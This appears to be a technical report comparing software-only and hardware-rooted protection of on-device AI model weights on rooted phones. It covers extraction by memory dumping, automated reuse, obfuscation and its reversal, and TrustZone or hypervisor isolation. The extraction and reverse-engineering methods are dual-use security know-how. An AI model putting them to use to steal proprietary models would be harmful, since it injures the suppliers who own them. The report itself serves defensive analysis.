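# Protecting AI models on consumer devices whose operating system is rooted: software-only and hardware-rooted protection compared

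## What a rooted device lets its owner or an intruder see

On-device AI means running a trained model on the user's phone or laptop instead of on a supplier's server. An app gives the model a photo or a typed question, and the device's chips compute the answer without a network connection. Users get privacy and speed, and developers spend less on servers. For years these were mostly small models, such as face detectors and bank-card scanners, but language models now run on devices too. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI and defences against them, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cite the E2B and E4B versions of Google's Gemma 4, which target phones.

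A model is mostly its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the plan of how they fit together) has the model. The supplier wants to keep the weights secret on a machine that somebody else owns. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for running language models in protected hardware, warns that a leak gives competitors a model that may have cost millions of dollars to develop. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) adds that thieves who hold a face-recognition model can search it for as long as they like for inputs that fool it.

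On an unrooted phone, the operating system provides much of the protection. A device is rooted when its owner, or an intruder exploiting a flaw, gains the highest operating-system privileges; on Apple devices this is called jailbreaking. The attacker who matters most here controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can normally read and change the memory of every ordinary program. Suppliers protect models in two broad ways. Software-only protection uses encryption, tamper checks and obfuscation (changing code or weights so that they still work but are hard to understand or reuse), all of which run as ordinary programs under that kernel. Hardware-rooted protection relies on the processor to protect secrets and enforce isolation, whatever the operating system does. This report compares how well each works once an attacker controls the kernel.

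### A model's path through the phone

Suppose an app uses a language model with eight billion weights, which take up about 8 GB at one byte each. The model arrives either inside the app's installation package or as a separate download. Anyone can unpack the package on a computer and copy an unencrypted model, without a rooted device. Sun and colleagues found that 602 of 1,468 Android apps with on-device models (41%) left the models unencrypted. A separately downloaded model is normally encrypted in transit, but the app decrypts it in its own memory, where the kernel can read it.

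The app then saves the file to flash storage. The kernel runs the file system, so it can read every byte of the file. This exposes the weights unless the file is encrypted.

If the model files are encrypted, the key needs protecting instead. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes how the developer sets a compiler flag so that Xcode, Apple's build tool, encrypts the model while compiling the app. The key goes to Apple's server, according to *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* by the security firm Securing. When the app loads the model, the phone fetches the key and stores it locally, according to an answer in the Apple developer forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*. In Samsung's version, described in Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model*, a system service checks the calling app's name, developer key and version against a policy file and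 requests the decryption key from what Samsung calls a trusted applet.

The kernel can read a key that ends up in an app's ordinary memory, but not one in the phone's hardware key store, which Android apps have been able to use since 2011. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) says such hardware can keep credentials from an attacker who has compromised the main operating system.

An attacker who controls the kernel can get the model without getting the key. A hardware key store decrypts data for an app without releasing the key, but it returns the decrypted data to the app, where the attacker can read them. Ordinary inference needs the plaintext weights in memory. Sun and colleagues ran protected apps and used a deliberately simple tool to find the memory buffers that held the decrypted models. They reported that this exposed the models in 66% of those apps. Some vendors had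 encrypted their files several times, but the models still appeared in memory as plaintext.

The weights move from memory to the accelerator, the graphics or neural processor (GPU or NPU) that does most of the arithmetic. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another design for protected language models, reports that existing phones leave the NPU under the control of the main operating system. The kernel's driver therefore sets up each job. Accelerators also fetch data by direct memory access, reading memory without going through the main processor. An attacker who controls an accelerator can try to use it to reach memory that the main processor blocks them from accessing.

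The kernel can also read the user's question on the way in and the answer on the way out, even in some strongly protected designs. Wu and colleagues' system, for example, hides the weights but not an ordinary app's questions and answers. Those pairs are also valuable to an attacker. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers instrumented Android apps, recorded queries and responses, and trained substitute models on them without opening the original models.

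### What the kernel cannot reach

Nearly all phones use processors of Arm's design, which rank software by what it may touch. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022) gives the usual arrangement as four exception levels, numbered from EL0 to EL3:

- EL0 holds the apps.
- EL1 holds the kernel, which on Android is Linux.
- EL2 holds a hypervisor, if the phone has one. This is software that runs beneath operating systems and decides which memory each may use.
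- EL3 holds the secure monitor, a small piece of firmware.

Each level can access the settings of lower-numbered levels, but not those of higher-numbered levels. An app at EL0 cannot call the hypervisor or the monitor directly and has to ask the kernel to make the call. Every request an app sends to protected hardware therefore passes through the kernel, whether or not the device is rooted.

A second division cuts across the levels. Arm's TrustZone technology splits the processor into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. Software in the secure world can read both worlds' memory, but software in the normal world can read only its own. The processor switches between the two only through the monitor at EL3. On phones, TrustZone is the usual form of trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor and memory that the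 main operating system cannot read. Phones already use it for jobs much smaller than running an 8 GB model. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) lists checking the screen-lock code, matching fingerprints, storing keys and managing rights to films and music.

Android's hypervisor, pKVM, offers a different kind of isolation. It can set up a protected virtual machine, a small separate system whose memory it hides from the main operating system. According to *AVF architecture*, in the Android Open Source Project's public documentation, pKVM does this with a second set of page tables, the lists that determine which memory a program may use. The kernel manages the first set and pKVM manages the second. When a protected machine receives a page of memory, pKVM removes the kernel's access to that page. Devices that read memory directly need a similar filter in hardware. pKVM is attractive because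 it is small. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security* page, the part that enforces these rules has roughly 10,000 lines of code, against 20 million for the whole Linux kernel. Wu and colleagues count 9,756 published vulnerabilities in Linux, which suggests why its size matters.

All of this depends on the phone having started the right hypervisor and the right secure-world software. Verified boot is meant to ensure this by checking at start-up that each piece of system software carries an approved signature. The manufacturer holds the private signing key, and the phone keeps the matching public key in tamper-resistant storage. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state* page, a phone with a locked bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) starts only properly signed software. An unlocked phone shows a warning and then starts software even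 if it isn't properly signed.

Attestation gives a remote party a statement of what hardware and software a device is running, signed with a key held in secure hardware. On Android, a supplier's server can trace the signature back to a known Google key and then read the system version, the patch level, whether the bootloader was unlocked and the result of the boot check. The statement describes the phone as it was when the secure hardware created the key being attested.

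### Who is attacking

The weakest attacker is an app without root. Android gives every app its own user identity, and the kernel stops one app from reading another's files or memory. While the kernel is intact, a model in an app's private storage is reasonably safe from other apps. This sandbox doesn't stop a person from unpacking the installation package elsewhere, so the model needs encryption even when the attacker lacks root.

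Malware that exploits the kernel after a clean start is a much more serious threat. Wu and colleagues design against this case, in which verified boot confirms that the kernel is sound when the phone starts, and an attacker later takes it over through a bug. pKVM's design assumes the same order of events. The kernel helps set up the hypervisor during start-up, then drops to a lower privilege level, and from then on the hypervisor treats it as possibly compromised. The hypervisor and the secure world are already in place and unaltered when the exploit runs. An owner who roots a locked phone with an exploit is in the same technical position as the malware.

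Android supports unlocking the bootloader and installing a modified system, so an owner can do this without exploiting a bug. Once the owner confirms the unlock and the phone wipes the user's data, the owner can replace partitions that verified boot normally protects. These include the partition that contains pKVM, the hypervisor meant to restrict the kernel. An unlocked device may therefore be running the owner's version of pKVM, and according to the Android documentation, nobody should rely on pKVM on such a device.

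Even when an attacker fully controls the kernel on both phones, the exploited phone started with approved software and probably still has its isolation beneath the kernel, whereas the unlocked phone may never have had it. The unlocked phone's attestation shows its state, so a supplier's server can decline to send it a decryption key. But a phone exploited after a clean boot can still accurately report that it booted cleanly.

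TrustZone's software is separate from the Android system image, so replacing Android does not by itself replace the secure world. Wang and colleagues rely on secure boot to verify the secure world's software, but whether that check still works once the bootloader is unlocked depends on how the manufacturer built the earlier stages of start-up. Some phones, including Google's Pixels, let the owner install a signing key and lock the bootloader again. The phone then verifies its software against the owner's key instead of the built-in one. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* page, Android marks this state yellow, a locked phone using the built-in key green, and an unlocked phone orange.

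Someone who opens the case and probes the hardware bypasses all the software levels. Wang et al. and Wu et al. both leave physical attacks out of scope. Wang et al. do so because TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption, so weights hidden from the kernel may still be stored as plaintext in the memory chip. Some phones have a separate tamper-resistant chip that Google designed to withstand such probing, but it protects keys, and the model runs elsewhere.

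| Attacker | Is software-only protection designed to stop it? | Is hardware-rooted protection designed to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| App without root | Yes, together with the operating system's sandbox | Yes |
| Malware that takes the kernel after a clean start | No, it can only slow the attacker | Yes |
| Owner who unlocks the bootloader and installs a changed system | No, it can only slow the attacker | In part: a server can withhold the key, but pKVM's isolation no longer counts |
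| Person who opens the case and probes the hardware | No | Mostly not: tamper-resistant chips protect keys, not a running model |

The table describes what is intended, not how well any product achieves it, and the situations in its rows are not equally likely. Huang and colleagues observe that attacks on a running model are practical when attackers use their own instrumented devices, and harder against somebody else's phone. A thief who wants the weights can normally use their own device. If every customer receives the same weights, one copy is enough, so the thief can buy whichever supported phone is easiest to break into.

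### What the supplier is trying to protect

Protecting a model can mean keeping its weights secret, which gets most of the attention, or controlling who uses it. These goals are separate because a thief can run a model without understanding it. Sun and colleagues point out that obfuscation may make a model hard to read but does not prevent an attacker from reusing it. Use can also be restricted after the model file has leaked. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that ties a model to one app through a key generated from the app's signature, so that a leaked copy gives useless predictions in any other app.

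An attacker can spoil a model's answers by rewriting some of its weights or by inserting code that rotates or rescales images before they reach the model. Keeping the weights secret does not protect against tampered inputs. A protected model can also fail to run, because pKVM leaves scheduling to the main kernel, which may never give the protected virtual machine any processor time.

A rooted device can also expose the user's data, such as chat history and screen content. The interests of the supplier and the owner can conflict here. If malware compromises the kernel, both are victims, and one protected environment can serve them both. But an owner who unlocks the phone to extract the weights is the supplier's adversary as well as the person whose data the phone is supposed to keep private. A design can therefore be good at protecting either the weights or the user's data but poor at protecting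 the other, as Wu and colleagues' design is for ordinary apps.

Researchers have studied some of these goals more than others. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025. About half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers concerned inputs crafted to fool a model, which none of the defence papers addressed. The dispute over rooted devices is also mainly about the weights, and it has four positions.

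Supporters of software-only protection argue that encryption, obfuscation and tamper checks make copying difficult enough for most models, even though a determined attacker will get through. Supporters of full isolation want to run the whole model in a TEE or a protected virtual machine, so that the kernel never has plaintext weights to read. Supporters of split inference would keep only the sensitive part of the model in the TEE and run the heavy arithmetic on the ordinary accelerator. Earlier versions of this approach leaked, according to *Amulet* (2025), either because some layers were unprotected or because the disguised weights still revealed information. Others argue that a supplier should assume that any model it ships will be copied, and should keep off the device anything it cannot risk having copied.

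## The case for software-only protection

A developer can put software-only protection on every phone an app supports, including old and cheap ones. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents an obfuscation tool for AI models on phones, avoids designs that need extra hardware because Android cannot supply the right environment to millions of apps. Software protection also lets the model keep using the phone's accelerator. Sun and colleagues found that 797 of the 1,468 machine-learning apps they studied (54%) used the GPU, which a TEE could not easily reach at the time. The two obfuscation tools described below slow models by only about 1%.

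Supporters also point out that many thieves are not very determined. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and took this as a sign of illegal use. A company that would copy an unprotected model from a rival's app may well give up on an encrypted one. Huang and colleagues call model theft "far from trivial" even for skilled attackers, because developers use their own encryption and model formats, which make a model hard to find, decrypt and rebuild.

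Software-only protection can be useful even if it is eventually broken. Suppose a supplier replaces its bank-card scanner every six months, and a skilled person needs four months to break the protection. The thief gets a model with two months of commercial life left, and might have done better to train one. On this view, the supplier only needs to make copying cost more than the copy is worth, and whether it succeeds depends on how long the protection lasts in practice.

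### Encryption, keys and tamper checks

File encryption protects against the easiest theft, in which somebody unpacks the app on a computer and copies the model. SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity so that Google Messages can blur it, lacked this protection. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found its model in an unencrypted file on a Pixel 6, then used the copy to craft images that fool the detector.

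SafetyCore's weights were quantized, meaning that Google had rounded them to small integers to save space. This might look like a form of protection, but it is easy to reverse. If *q* is the stored integer, the original weight is approximately

*w* ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*)

where *s* is a scale and *z* is an offset. With a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 10, a stored 60 becomes a weight of 1.0. The phone needs *s* and *z* to run the model, so whoever takes the model gets them too. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt a full-precision version this way and saw no significant difference from the original.

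Encryption would have closed that route, but the app would then need a key. An attacker who finds a key in the app's code or memory can decrypt the file anywhere. A hardware key store forces the attacker to work on a phone that holds the key, but it still returns the decrypted weights to the app, where the kernel can read them. If an app uses the hardware key only to unlock a second key, which then decrypts the file in ordinary memory, the kernel can read the second key as well.

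Before loading a model, an app can also check for root, changes to its own code, or a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and inspects its memory. Some suppliers of licensed models check the app's licence before they release the decryption key. MMGuard, the tool that ties a model to one app, also prevents altered models from running. Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard adds an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up and that it worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps.

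These checks are useful against people who run standard tools on an ordinary phone. They are much weaker against an attacker who controls the kernel, because that attacker can make the kernel return false information to a check or change the code that acts on the result. Huang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for MMGuard and similar tools, which must create their credentials and verify the model inside software that an attacker can modify.

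### Apple's encrypted Core ML models

Core ML, Apple's system for running models inside apps, combines encryption with obfuscated key handling. In January 2026, Dawid Pastuszak of Securing published an attempt to bypass this protection.

Pastuszak found that Apple's compiler encrypts the model with AES-128, a standard cipher whose 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Nobody can try them all, so an attacker needs to obtain either the key or the decrypted model. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key. The phone's request to Apple's server identifies the model, the key and the developer's team. Apple has heavily obfuscated the code that builds this request and the code that later uses the stored key. Pastuszak looked for a way to obtain the raw key but did not find one, so the file stayed encrypted.

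Pastuszak then attached a debugger to the running app and traced its calls to Core ML for predictions. This let Pastuszak supply other inputs and get the model's answers. Core ML decrypted and ran the model as usual, so the attack did not have to get past Apple's key protection.

This result partly supports the case for software-only protection. Pastuszak could use the model through that app on that device, but had no file to sell, retrain or move to an Android phone. The study is weaker evidence on whether Apple keeps the weights secret, because it focused on the key and reports no attempt to find the decrypted weights in memory.

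### Obfuscating the model

Obfuscation is meant to help where encryption stops, by making the model hard to use even for somebody who can open the file. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool for TensorFlow Lite, which they describe as the most widely used system for running models on phones. Normally an app contains a model file, which lists the layers and their weights, and a library that knows how to compute each type of layer. The tool rewrites both in five ways:

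- It gives every layer a random name. A convolution layer, the basic part of many image models, might become "Tozwyu".
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled code of the library.
- It replaces the recorded size of each layer's output with a false one.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds extra layers that do not affect the answer.

The modified library is built to ignore the right parts, so the model's answers stay exactly the same. In tests on ten models, the time for 1,000 inputs rose from 108.8 to 110.2 seconds on average, and memory use rose by about 20%. The model and library together grew by between 3.2 and 59.8 MB, mostly because each renamed layer needs its own copy of the code. The tools attackers normally use to read or convert model files no longer worked.

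All ten models were small, with the largest file about 66 MB, and handled tasks such as recognizing fruit or judging depth in a photo. The same overhead may not apply to an 8 GB language model. The tool is also designed to protect against an attacker who studies the files, but an attacker with root access can watch the model run.

### Why a working model has to appear in memory

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs *x* by its weights *W* and adds a second set of learned numbers, *b*:

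*y* = *Wx* + *b*

The processor cannot compute *y* from AES-encrypted weights, because the encrypted numbers have no useful arithmetic relation to the originals. Before it multiplies, the program needs either *W* itself or other numbers that its code can turn into the right *y*. A software-only design keeps both the numbers and the code in ordinary memory, which the kernel can read.

A program can make the attacker's job harder by decrypting one layer at a time and erasing each layer after use. But the attacker can collect the layers one by one, and run the model again to get any they missed. Keeping a weight only in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on, doesn't help much either, because the kernel can pause a program at almost any point and read its registers.

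An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore, in principle, always obtain either the original weights or an equivalent set of numbers together with the code that uses them. Either one is a working model. How much effort this takes is a separate question, and it is the one that matters to somebody who only wants to delay a thief.

Zhou and colleagues measured this by attacking the kind of obfuscation they had proposed a year earlier. They used dynamic instrumentation, which inserts monitoring code into a running program. The library had to assemble the real weights before each calculation, so their tool could record them at that moment without working out how they had been hidden. It identified fake layers by testing which ones made no difference to the output. Across the same ten models, the tool recovered 98.76% of the weights and correctly told real layers from fake ones 99.89% of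 the time. Each model took between 5 and 20 minutes.

Their new defence, DynaMO, avoids restoring the original weights at all. Suppose two layers compute *h* = *W*₁*x* + *b*₁ and then *y* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂. DynaMO picks a random number *a* and stores *aW*₁, *ab*₁ and *W*₂/*a* instead. The first layer now produces *ah*, which is wrong by a factor of *a*, and the second layer cancels the error:

(*W*₂/*a*)(*ah*) + *b*₂ = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂ = *y*

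If *a* is 0.5, a weight of 0.8 in the first layer becomes 0.4, and a weight of 3 in the second becomes 6. The two layers don't have to be adjacent, and DynaMO chooses many such pairs at random. It can also make the extra layers contribute to the model's computation, so that removing one changes the answer.

Real networks put a simple non-linear step between many layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Scaling its input by a positive *a* scales its output by the same factor. Some phone models also cap the result at a maximum. For these, DynaMO keeps *a* below 1 and applies the cap again after undoing the scaling.

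DynaMO was much more effective against the same attack tool, which recovered only 52.52% of the weights and classified nearly all the extra layers as real. On a Xiaomi phone, the protected models took an average of 74.8 seconds to process 1,000 inputs, about 1% longer than the 73.9 seconds for the unprotected models.

The 52.52% figure can mislead, though, because it counts a weight as recovered only if it matches the original, and a thief doesn't need the original weights. The network with 0.4 and 6 gives the same answers as the one with 0.8 and 3, so a complete copy of the disguised layers, including the extra ones, is also a working model. DynaMO does make it harder for the tool to rebuild the model, since the tool correctly identified the function of only 57.60% of the layers. But Zhou and colleagues tested DynaMO with a tool designed for the older obfuscation, and a thief who knew about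 DynaMO could write a better one. Huang and colleagues see this as a general limit on obfuscation, which has to reproduce the original function whenever an authorized user runs the model.

### What happened to real apps

Two large studies of Android apps suggest how well software protection has worked in practice. Both are several years old, so they are better evidence about the methods than about today's apps.

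Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their first tool searched the apps for machine-learning libraries and model files, and used the randomness of each file's contents to judge whether it was encrypted. By this measure, 41% of the machine-learning apps left their models unprotected. In one Chinese store, 66% of the machine-learning apps had protected models, compared with 26% on Google Play.

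Their memory-searching tool usually captured a decrypted model just before the app released the memory. They meant it to show what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do. Besides the 66% success rate, they report extracting 18 distinct models, which 347 apps used (43% of the apps with protected models). Suppliers often sell the same model to many developers, so extracting it once can expose it in every app that uses it. One encrypted model for checking that a face belongs to a live person turned up in 81 apps.

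In *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use the models without extracting them. They started with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play, as of September 2021, and identified 2,207 that seemed to run models on the phone. Removing apps that crashed or had no relevant service they could identify left 1,511.

Their tool finds the few functions through which an app's main code calls its machine-learning library. It works out the order they run in and the inputs they take, then calls them inside the running app with inputs the attacker chooses. The app loads and decrypts its own model, and often passes its own licence check. The attack succeeded on 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (83%), counting only cases where the results matched the app's normal output. Generating the script for an app took about a minute on average.

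Protecting the model file made little difference. The percentages that Ren and colleagues give imply that about 1,110 of the apps had encrypted or custom-format models, and the tool worked on 978 of these apps, or 88%. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that encryption and code obfuscation are not enough to prevent automated reuse.

Software protection may be stronger than the study suggests, for two reasons. As with Core ML, getting a model to produce outputs is different from copying its weights. Ren and colleagues also left out apps that common tools could not unpack, whose developers had tried hardest to protect them. The results show that ordinary protection in popular apps was weak, but they provide little evidence about the best that software can do.

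One of the stronger options is to compile the whole model into machine code, leaving no separate model file to find. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that compilers merge layers and disguise their functions, which defeats traditional extraction methods. Researchers have responded with decompilers built for neural networks, such as *NeuroDeX* (2025). Huang and colleagues describe another, REDLC, that can turn a compiled program back into a model an attacker can retrain.

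### What cryptography can and cannot promise

The obfuscation methods so far are supported by measurements, but none has been proven to keep anything secret. DynaMO's proof shows only that the obfuscated model gives the right answers. Theorists have asked whether a better obfuscator could exist.

Ideally, software protection would scramble a program so thoroughly that having its code reveals nothing beyond what anyone could learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program, by constructing programs that cannot be protected this way. Suppose a program C returns a secret number when given the right password, and zero otherwise. A second program, D, takes any program as input, tries the password on it and reports whether it returns the secret number.

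Somebody who can only send inputs to C and D will almost certainly never guess the password that makes C return something other than zero, so they cannot tell C from a program that always returns zero. But somebody who has C's code can give it to D, which tests whether a program behaves like C. The test works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because the scrambled version must still behave like C. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no method can obfuscate in the ideal sense.

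The theorem shows that some specially built programs cannot be hidden, so no obfuscation method works for every program. It doesn't show that a face detector or a language model is one of those programs, and it doesn't rule out methods that merely make an attack harder. Theorists have since found ways to achieve a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them the scrambled version came from.

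A more practical problem for a supplier is that an obfuscated program still works when somebody copies it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for software flaws, points out that every obfuscator, even a theoretical one, preserves what a program does. Perfect obfuscation could stop a thief from reading a card scanner's weights, but not from using a copy to scan cards.

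Homomorphic encryption offers a much stronger guarantee, because it allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, it can add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 5 and produce an encrypted 8. In principle, a phone could hold only encrypted weights, combine them with the user's photo and produce an encrypted answer. The unencrypted weights would never appear in memory, so the argument about plaintext would not apply.

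The phone or a server still has to decrypt the answer. If the key is in the phone's ordinary memory, the kernel can read it and use it to decrypt the weights. If the supplier keeps the key on a server, the phone has to contact the server for every answer, so the model can't be used offline, which was one reason for putting it on the phone. Putting the key in secure hardware would work better, but the protection would no longer be software-only.

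The other obstacle is the extra memory and computing time. Encrypted numbers take up far more space than ordinary ones, and each multiplication adds noise that the computer must eventually remove with a slow extra step. Comparisons, which ReLU needs, are especially difficult. Computing on encrypted numbers is typically orders of magnitude slower than ordinary arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues doubt that cryptographic methods suit phone models because of this overhead, although they give no measurements. DynaMO uses the idea of computing with disguised numbers, but it multiplies weights by a hidden factor, which is far weaker than encrypting them.

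### What AI does to the cost of an attack

If software protection works by using up an attacker's time, it gets weaker as attacks take less time. Much of that time goes into reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. AI systems have become very good at this.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program used a custom communication protocol, and the other was an encrypted file manager. The models had a standard set of reverse-engineering tools but could not run the programs. A grader checked how many of seven key facts about each program the models had understood.

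Three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored within one point of the ten best people on both programs. They were also 7.2 times as fast on the first program, averaging 10.5 minutes compared with 75 for the people, and 4.2 times as fast on the second, averaging 11.1 minutes compared with 46.6. Kimi K3's weights are public, so an attacker could run it without depending on a company that might refuse the request.

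If the same ratios applied to the card scanner in the earlier example, four months of work would shrink to about two and a half to four weeks. The thief would have a current model for around five months instead of two. This is only an illustration, since the test programs were small and neither contained a protected neural network. Doria and colleagues also examined 4,000 real programs. Depending on the group, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large to fit into a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once), even after decompilation.

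Reports from outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. Koebler (2026) writes in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI now easily decompiles games, which used to be extremely difficult. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), a site closed because AI had damaged the community around the work, although Koebler's headline attributes the closure to easier decompilation. The closure is therefore weaker evidence than the decompiled games themselves.

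Obfuscation still hinders AI systems. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine models on programs disguised with up to six methods. At the heaviest level, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 63% on the benchmark's measure of how much of a program's meaning was preserved, ahead of a model trained specifically for the task at 58%. The systems tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are much older than those that matched the human experts. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) concludes that misleading names and scrambled control flow still hinder current language models, though reasoning models handle them better. Defenders are also designing obfuscation specifically to impede AI analysis. *Acoda* (2026) generates many disguised versions of a program and evolves those that are hardest for language models to analyse.

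These defences make code harder to understand, but an attacker on a rooted phone can run it as well as read it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* explains that an AI agent can check its guesses about an obfuscated program by running the program. A model thief can easily test a reconstructed model by giving it and the app the same photo and comparing the answers. If they differ, the agent can try again without an expert supervising.

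The supplier can change the obfuscation with every release, so that an attacker has to repeat some of the work. This protects the new weights, but not a model that somebody has already extracted. Software-only protection therefore suits a small model that the supplier replaces often much better than an expensive one that has to stay valuable for years.

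## The case for running the whole model in isolated hardware

An expensive model that must stay secret for years needs protection that lasts even as attackers get faster. Supporters of full isolation argue that a running model's weights stay secret only in memory the kernel cannot read. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that the memory-dumping attacks that work on many apps would have been impossible if those apps had run their models in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

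The old objection to running the whole model in isolated hardware is that it is too slow. Early systems ran the model inside the TEE on the main processor, without an accelerator. Later systems made better use of that processor. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe SmartZone, which lets a model in TrustZone use several processor threads and allocate secure memory as needed. Three newer prototypes have weakened the speed objection considerably by also using the accelerator. TZ-LLM and FlexServe run language models in TrustZone's secure world, while ASGARD runs smaller models in a protected virtual machine.

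### Too little memory and no accelerator

Manufacturers set TrustZone up for small jobs, so the secure world typically has only 10 to 32 MB of memory, according to Moon and colleagues. The eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 needs about 8 GB, and phones have at most 24 GB.

A manufacturer could reserve 8 GB of memory when the phone starts, but other apps would permanently lose the use of it. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB was using 8.83 GB immediately after start-up. On their test board, permanently reserving 8 GB cut a database's speed by 43%.

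The alternative is to take the memory when the user asks a question and give it back afterwards. TrustZone makes this slow because it can protect only a few regions, typically eight, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. A busy phone's free memory is scattered in small pieces. To clear 8 GB in one stretch, Linux has to copy other programs' data elsewhere and update its records of where that data is. This took up to 4.2 seconds in tests by Wang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues measured 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory, which can be scattered.

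The other obstacle is the accelerator, or NPU, which manufacturers assign to the normal world, where apps use it for jobs such as recognizing objects and improving photos. TrustZone can move the NPU to the secure world, but it needs a driver there. Wang and colleagues estimate that the Linux driver for their NPU, with the parts of Linux it depends on, has more than 60,000 lines of code. Copying all that into the secure world could add many bugs to the software that is supposed to be safest. Restarting the driver would also take 32 milliseconds at every switch between worlds.

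Doing without the NPU is much worse. A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). A token is a word or part of a word. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic that the NPU can do in parallel. On Wang and colleagues' board, the NPU made prefill 12.5 times as fast but decoding only 1.3 times as fast. Without it, their eight-billion-weight model needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, so the user would wait almost three minutes for the first word of the answer.

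### TZ-LLM loads the weights in the order it uses them

Wang and colleagues first measured a simple design that starts from scratch for each question. It took 11.6 seconds to get ready to process the prompt. Setting up the inference software took 2.3 seconds, clearing the memory up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights 0.9 seconds. Reading the model file from storage took most of the remaining four seconds or so. An unprotected model also has to set up its software and read its file, so protection accounts for only part of the 11.6 seconds.

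TZ-LLM does the same work in small pieces, and does much of it while the model is already computing:

1. The encrypted model file stays in ordinary storage. A key that the hardware protects encrypts the model's own key. Only the secure world's operating system can decrypt the model key, and it gives access only to the trusted program that runs the model.
2. The trusted program requests memory for the next part of the weights. The normal system supplies a block, and the secure system checks that it directly follows the previous one.
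3. The normal system reads the encrypted weights into this block. The kernel can see them at this point, but it doesn't have the key.
4. The secure system extends its protected region over the block, which shuts the kernel out. The trusted program decrypts the weights there, and uses checksums to detect a forged file.
5. The processor and NPU start computing with these weights while the program prepares the next part.

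This works because a language model always uses its layers in the same order. While the NPU computes layer 1, the processor can decrypt layer 2 and layer 3 can load from storage. After the answer, the program frees memory from the end of the region as other apps need it. This keeps the region unbroken and the early layers in memory longest, so the next answer can start with them immediately. The method is less efficient for models that use only some of their weights for each answer, because TZ-LLM loads all the weights anyway.

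TZ-LLM also splits the NPU driver in two. The full driver stays in the normal world, where it manages power and schedules jobs. A second driver, about 1,000 lines long, runs in the secure world and only launches protected jobs. For each one, it puts an empty placeholder in the normal driver's queue. When the normal driver reaches the placeholder, the secure driver blocks the kernel's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and then lets the NPU read the protected weights. If it gave the NPU access first, a job that the kernel had already started could copy the weights out. The secure driver also numbers its jobs so that a hostile kernel cannot repeat or reorder them.

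Wang and colleagues tested four models on realistic prompts, including conversations and instructions for operating a phone. TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce its first token than an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage for each question. Decoding was 1.3% to 4.9% slower.

Those figures depend heavily on the comparison and on the length of the prompt. With 128-token prompts, the added delay before the first token rose to between 22.2% and 55.3%, because there was too little computation to hide all the extra work. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead reached 8.5 times at worst, but was only 13.0% to 18.9% for 512-token prompts. An assistant that people use all day would probably stay in memory on an unprotected phone, so the larger figure is the relevant one for short questions unless TZ-LLM also keeps some of its weights loaded.

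### FlexServe hides scattered pages

FlexServe, a system by Wu and colleagues, also runs the model in the secure world, but it keeps the weights in memory that a hypervisor protects. Its monitor, which runs partly at the hypervisor's level (EL2), removes individual pages from the kernel's view, and the secure world's operating system then makes them available to the model. These pages can be anywhere in memory, so the phone doesn't have to move other programs' data first. FlexServe can therefore get 8 GB of memory in 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44.

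The normal system can't read the hidden pages, but it still manages them and can request some back when memory runs short. The program running the model chooses which pages to give up. It overwrites pages of weights with zeros, since an encrypted copy is still in storage. It encrypts and saves pages that hold the model's record of the conversation before wiping them. The normal system regains access to the pages only after the program has wiped them. In tests where apps and the model took turns, the apps kept 97.2% of their normal speed on average.

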